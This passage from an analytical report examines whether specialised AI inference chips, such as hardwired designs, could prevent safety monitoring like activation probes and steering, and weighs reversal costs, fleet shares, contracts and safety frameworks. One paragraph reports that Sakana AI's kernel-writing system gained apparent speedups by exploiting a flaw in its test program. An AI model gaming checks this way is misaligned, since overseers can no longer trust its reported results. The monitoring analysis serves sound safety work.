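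The opposite error is also possible, because some ideas may have suited the available hardware so poorly that researchers gave up on them before publishing anything. Even published ideas can be neglected for a long time. Engineers proposed systolic arrays, the grids of multipliers at the centre of every TPU, in the 1970s. Jouppi (2025), in *Architectures for the AI Era*, says that mainstream computer designers had largely forgotten them by the time Google took them up in 2013. Their revival is now well known, but there is no way to count the neglected ideas that were never revived.

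## How quickly could a bad hardware commitment be reversed?

A company that regrets its choice of inference chip could recover within minutes or be stuck for years. The recovery time depends on whether the fault lies in the software, one chip design or the whole fleet, and on how much other hardware the company can get.

| Remedy | Time | Approximate cost | What it restores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move work to GPUs the company already has | Minutes, if the model is ready to run there | The GPU premium on the traffic that moves | Every technique that works on a GPU |
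| Rewrite the serving software | Days to months | Up to hundreds of engineering hours | Whatever the chip's circuits allow |
| Put new weights in a hardwired chip | Two months, according to Taalas, plus installation | $44.3 million for a 120-billion-weight model, by Liu and colleagues' estimate | A corrected model, but not a missing circuit |
| Design a new chip | Two to three years | $30 million to $184 million, before volume production | Any technique the new design supports |
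| Replace an installed fleet | Three to six years at the normal pace | $20 billion to $22 billion for the computing power of a million H100s | The same, for all users |

### Falling back on GPUs

The quickest remedy is to send requests to different chips, which Google already automates for its cloud customers. *Enterprise-Grade Precision for Long-Context Multimodal Embedding Inference on Cloud TPU* (Su and Kwak, 2026) describes serving software that sends requests to GPUs when a customer's reserved TPUs are full, without interrupting the service. An operator could use the same mechanism to move requests off a chip that cannot run a safety technique, as long as it had prepared the model for both kinds of hardware and could find enough GPUs.

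Finding the chips is the harder part. Demand still outstrips supply, according to *What you need to know about AI chips*, updated in November 2026 by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that the hourly price of a GPU had risen about 30% by May. It also reports that, to get capacity at short notice, Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to rent part of xAI's Colossus 2 data centre and all of Colossus 1, which has the computing power of about 300,000 H100s. That is at most $50,000 per H100 per year, and less once the share of Colossus 2 is counted.

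Speed could also be a problem. In the ideal case worked out earlier, a Rubin GPU decodes a total of 31,000 tokens per second for 208 users with moderately long texts, nearly twice what an HC1 produces for one user. But each GPU user gets only about 150 tokens per second, compared with 17,000 on the HC1. Even with plenty of GPUs available, they might be useless to a customer whose product depends on instant answers.

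### How hard is it to move code between chips?

Moving machine-learning software between types of chip was very hard in 2023. *The Grand Illusion* (Mince, Dinh and colleagues, 2023) tested more than 60 functions from each of three popular machine-learning frameworks on a GPU and a TPU, using the frameworks' own tests. On the TPU, 44% of the PyTorch functions failed at least some of their tests, compared with 8% on the GPU. PyTorch's 20 most-used functions did no better, with 46% failing on the TPU.

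More than 80% of the PyTorch functions that did run took over ten times as long on the TPU as on the GPU. Sorting slowed the most, from 0.16 milliseconds to 948. A real service would probably have slowed less, because a TPU program has to be compiled before it runs, and compilation takes up a larger share of a short test. The framework mattered more than the chip. In JAX, which Google developed with TPUs in mind, only 3% of functions failed on the TPU, and 92% of those tested ran faster on the TPU than on the GPU.

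Google has since tried three ways of running the serving program vLLM on TPUs. The first collected PyTorch operations into a graph and compiled it. The second translated PyTorch models into JAX, which caused new problems. The newest is TorchTPU, and Ibarra and colleagues report that getting the first large model to run well on it took hundreds of engineering hours. At an assumed $200 an hour, 500 hours would cost $100,000, which is trivial compared with the cost of the chips.

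At 100 tokens per second per user, Ibarra and colleagues put the cost of a million tokens at $0.18 on Google's Ironwood TPU and $0.22 on NVIDIA's B200. The comparison left out some optimizations that NVIDIA's customers can already use. With those, a newer NVIDIA system had about 30% better performance per dollar at mid-range response times. Even so, a PyTorch model on a TPU could compete on price by 2026, three years after many PyTorch functions had failed on TPUs.

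A successful port also has to reproduce the model's internal numbers closely enough for a probe to work. Su and Kwak ran a model that turns text into a vector and compared its output on a TPU with reference vectors. They required a cosine similarity of at least 0.999, where 1 means two vectors point in the same direction. Two vectors of equal length that just pass can still differ by about 4.5% of that length. This would usually affect a probe little, because most of the difference would lie in directions the probe ignores, but an operator should still test the probe's scores directly.

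### Can AI speed up the repairs?

AI systems are suited to writing kernels because a computer can check the result against a reference version and time it. In May 2025 Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve, a coding agent built on Gemini, had made an important kernel used in training Gemini 23% faster. The work took days of automated experiments, when it used to take experts weeks.

AI systems now do far more of labs' programming. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimated in October 2026 that the value of OpenAI researchers' coding-agent use was doubling roughly every month. That figure covers all kinds of code, so it doesn't show how quickly an agent could port a probe or a steering routine to an unfamiliar chip. But the next port will probably take less time than the hundreds of hours the TPU port took, especially since most of the low-level routines can be reused.

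However, the checks have to be good. In 2025 the Tokyo company Sakana AI found that its kernel-writing system had achieved some of its apparent speedups by exploiting a flaw in the test program. A faulty monitoring routine might be harder to notice than a faulty attention routine, because broken attention makes the model write nonsense, whereas a probe given the wrong input stops catching things without disrupting the service.

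AI also helps with chip design. AlphaEvolve produced a simplification to an arithmetic circuit that Google planned to use in a later TPU. But design is only part of the delay. With Jouppi's year for design and another for deployment, a fourfold speedup in design, from 12 months to 3, would reduce the total from 24 months to 15, a cut of only 38%.

### From a new chip to a new fleet

Taalas's two-month turnaround applies to new weights, which change only the HC1's wiring. Adding a missing read point might need new transistors, which would mean replacing many more of the photomasks. Chip designers often scatter unused logic gates across a chip so they can fix mistakes later by changing only the wiring. A hardwired chip with spare gates near the residual stream might get its read point in the same two months.

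A new design takes much longer. In 2020, Hooker estimated that it takes two to three years, and recent experience supports this. Etched announced Sohu in 2024 and installed its first customer's rack in July 2026. The costs in the table range from the $30 million Taalas spent to reach the HC1 to the $184 million Liu and colleagues estimate for their 16-chip design.

Even a finished design may have to wait for factory capacity while demand for AI chips exceeds supply. High-bandwidth memory has also become more expensive, as Ma and Patterson showed. Neither the HC1 nor Groq's LPU uses this memory, so a shortage of it could push buyers towards these chips and also make it harder to go back to GPUs.

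Epoch AI's *Methodology* puts the likely lifespan of an AI chip at three to six years. An owner can replace chips sooner, but has to buy new hardware and loses value on the old. In January 2025 Amazon shortened the accounting life of some of its servers from six years to five, citing the pace of AI development, while Meta lengthened its own to five and a half. If a company spreads the cost of a $50,000 machine evenly over five years and scraps it after two, it has to write off the remaining $30,000 at once. That money is already spent, so in principle it should not affect the decision, but managers still have to report the loss.

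The new hardware costs far more than any redesign. Apple reportedly paid $3.7 million to $4 million for each rack of 72 NVIDIA B300-generation GPUs. Each GPU counts as about 2.5 H100-equivalents, Epoch AI's unit for comparing chips by their peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic. A million H100-equivalents would take about 5,500 racks and cost $20 billion to $22 billion. Anthropic used roughly 1.2 million at the end of 2025, so replacing them all would cost $24 billion to $26 billion, or about seven or eight months of its compute spending at the rate of late 2026. The buildings and power connections could stay. According to Epoch AI, a site in Indiana that Amazon built for Anthropic has about 700,000 H100-equivalents and cost $35 billion. New GPU racks for it would cost less than half as much.

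Growth makes the problem smaller without anyone scrapping anything. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the total stock grows at the same rate, a chip's share of it falls by the same factor each year after sales of that chip stop:

share after t years = share today ÷ 2.5ᵗ

If companies stopped buying a chip that made up 20% of the stock, its share would fall to 8% after one year and about 3% after two. But fast growth also lets a mistake spread quickly. If a company growing at this rate bought only the wrong chip for a year, that chip would make up 60% of its fleet by the end of the year. The growth may also not last, since spending on AI hardware is already near $1 trillion a year. If the stock grew by only 30% a year, the chip that started at 20% would still make up 12% after two years.

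Long contracts can stop a company from changing course even if better chips are available. Particle.news' *Broadcom Seals 2031 Google TPU Deal as Anthropic Secures 3.5GW From 2027* describes a filing in which Broadcom, which helps Google make TPUs, agreed to supply future generations of them through 2031. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reports that Broadcom and two investment firms plan to supply OpenAI and Anthropic with more than 20 gigawatts of computing by the end of 2028. The first $35 billion of financing is for one gigawatt. TPUs are programmable, so these deals do not threaten probes or steering. But a company that accepted similar terms for a chip that doesn't allow access to activations could be tied to it for most of the chip's life.

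### How much of today's fleet is exposed?

Hardly any of the AI computing power that researchers have counted rules out a safety technique. The table combines Epoch AI's quarterly estimates with final-quarter figures from Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*. It also includes a correction from Epoch AI's *Changelog* that cut the estimated number of Trainium2 chips from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million.

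| Chips sold from 2022 to 2025 | Millions of H100-equivalents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA GPUs | 13.6 | 67% |
| Google TPUs | 3.8 | 18% |
| AMD GPUs | 1.2 | 6% |
| Amazon Trainium and Inferentia | 1.1 | 6% |
| Huawei Ascend | 0.7 | 3% |

Most of the figures behind these estimates could be off by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. The total includes retired chips and chips that were not yet running at the end of 2025.

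All five families are programmable, and nearly all of the chips in them can run a backward pass. The exceptions are Amazon's Inferentia and Google's TPUv4i, both designed only for inference. Together with Amazon's first Trainium chips, which the data do not separate from Inferentia, they make up about 1% of the total.

| Technique | Share of counted computing power that rules it out | Main obstacle on the rest |
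|---|---|---|
| Probes and steering | About 0% | Tools written for CUDA need new versions for the third that is not NVIDIA's |
| Test-time training | At most 1% | Memory for each user's private weights |
| Recurrent and looped models | About 0% | Some operations are slow |
| Weight-sparse models | About 0% | They need far more computation than dense models |

The share of inference-only chips is rising. Google's TPU 8i went into production in 2026, and Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of TPUs of all kinds in the third quarter. If sales grew steadily after 2025, the world had about 42 million H100-equivalents by then. Even if every TPU shipped that quarter had been an 8i, they would have been only about 5% of that total. The 8i is also programmable, so developers can still add probes and steering.

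Epoch AI's count covers only the largest designers, so it leaves out Groq, Cerebras, Etched and Taalas, whose chips raise the most doubt. These companies' sales are probably still small compared with those of the largest designers. Etched's contracts are worth a little over $1 billion, while NVIDIA took in $111 billion from computing hardware and related software in the nine months to October 2025. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) finds that startups' chips also appear in very few research papers compared with NVIDIA's.

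A type of chip can handle a larger share of the world's AI conversations than its share of arithmetic capacity suggests. Decoding speed depends mostly on memory bandwidth, and a Groq 3 LPU has about 45 times the memory bandwidth of an H100. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its 8-bit arithmetic capacity grew 2.6-fold. If a popular free chatbot moved to hardwired chips, those chips could handle a large share of the world's AI conversations with a very small share of its computing power.

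Labs also differ in how exposed they are. Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* estimates that TPUs provide about three quarters of Google's computing power, while Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* says that OpenAI mostly uses NVIDIA chips. Anthropic uses three kinds of chip, so it has engineers who know how to move a model between them and probes already adapted to each, but this doesn't give it spare capacity. At the end of 2025, about 500,000 of Anthropic's 1.2 million H100-equivalents were Trainium2 chips at the Indiana site. If those chips had turned out to lack something essential, Anthropic could not have moved two fifths of its work onto TPUs and GPUs that were already busy.

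### Cheap ways to keep options open

The circuits that would keep probes and steering possible on a hardwired chip are tiny. The HC1 has 53 billion transistors, and SRAM normally uses six per bit. The table gives rough transistor counts for these circuits on a chip of that size running Llama 3.1 8B, excluding wiring and control circuits.

| Addition | Size | Share of the chip's transistors | What it keeps possible |
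|---|---|---|---|
| A writable probe vector for every layer | 262 kB | 0.02% | Linear probes |
| A writable bias for every layer | 262 kB | 0.02% | Constant steering |
| A programmable unit with 450 multipliers | Perhaps 5 million transistors | 0.01% | Capping and conditional steering |
| Adapter memory for 42 million weights at 16 bits | 84 MB | 8% | Narrow corrections to the model |

The number of multipliers is based on the HC1's speed. At 17,000 tokens per second, each layer takes about 1.8 microseconds per token. Capping takes about 16,000 operations, so with 450 multipliers, each doing one multiplication and one addition per nanosecond, it would add 1% to the layer's time. With 16 multipliers, it would add more than a quarter. Sixteen would be enough for a probe, because the model can keep running while the probe's score is computed.

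Adapter memory is the only addition that would take up much chip area, and the HC1 already has some. Storing the adapter's weights in 4 bits each would reduce that area to about 2% of the chip. For the other additions, design and testing would probably cost more than the silicon.

A read point also creates a security risk, because activations can reveal much of what a user wrote. The chip should release activations only to authorized software, and an operator who needs only a probe's score can leave full activation vector export turned off.

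A buyer can protect itself through the purchase contract, without designing anything. The contract could require the supplier to document where software can read and edit the residual stream, and to keep that access working through later software updates. It could also include an acceptance test, in which the buyer runs a known probe on the new chip and compares its scores with those from a GPU. Su and Kwak's comparison of vectors is a simple model for such a test. These terms would mainly take lawyers' and engineers' time, although a supplier might raise its price to cover them.

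Some general-purpose capacity is still useful as a reserve. Suppose a company has to switch off its hardwired chips because of a serious flaw, and replacements take two months to make. If it has enough GPUs to handle 10% of its traffic, it can keep its most important customers online, but everyone else loses service. A reserve large enough for all the traffic would cancel the savings that led the company to buy the hardwired chips.

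### Who makes these decisions?

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of AI computing power at the end of 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the computing power they use, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). A lab that rents may be able to stop using a bad chip when its contract ends, without having to sell the hardware, but it has less say over what the chip can do.

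The largest tenants have bargaining power. Ibarra and colleagues expect Anthropic to use more TPUs than Google DeepMind by 2029, which gives Google a strong reason to consider Anthropic's requests for later designs. OpenAI commissioned its own chip, which Broadcom started shipping in 2026, so OpenAI can ask for a read point before a design is final. A small company that rents a few racks can only choose among the chips on offer.

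No law appears to require an AI chip to expose a model's activations. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, but it does not specify what hardware they must use. California's SB 53, a 2025 law, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks but lets them choose their safeguards. American export controls do set technical limits for chips, but only on performance, such as arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth.

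The labs' safety frameworks could fill the gap most easily. They generally specify which safeguards a model needs at a given level of capability but do not mention chips. A lab could add a rule that it will not serve a model on hardware that cannot run the safeguards promised for that model. The rule would not burden the lab while it used programmable chips, but the lab would have to address the question of access before signing a contract for any other kind.
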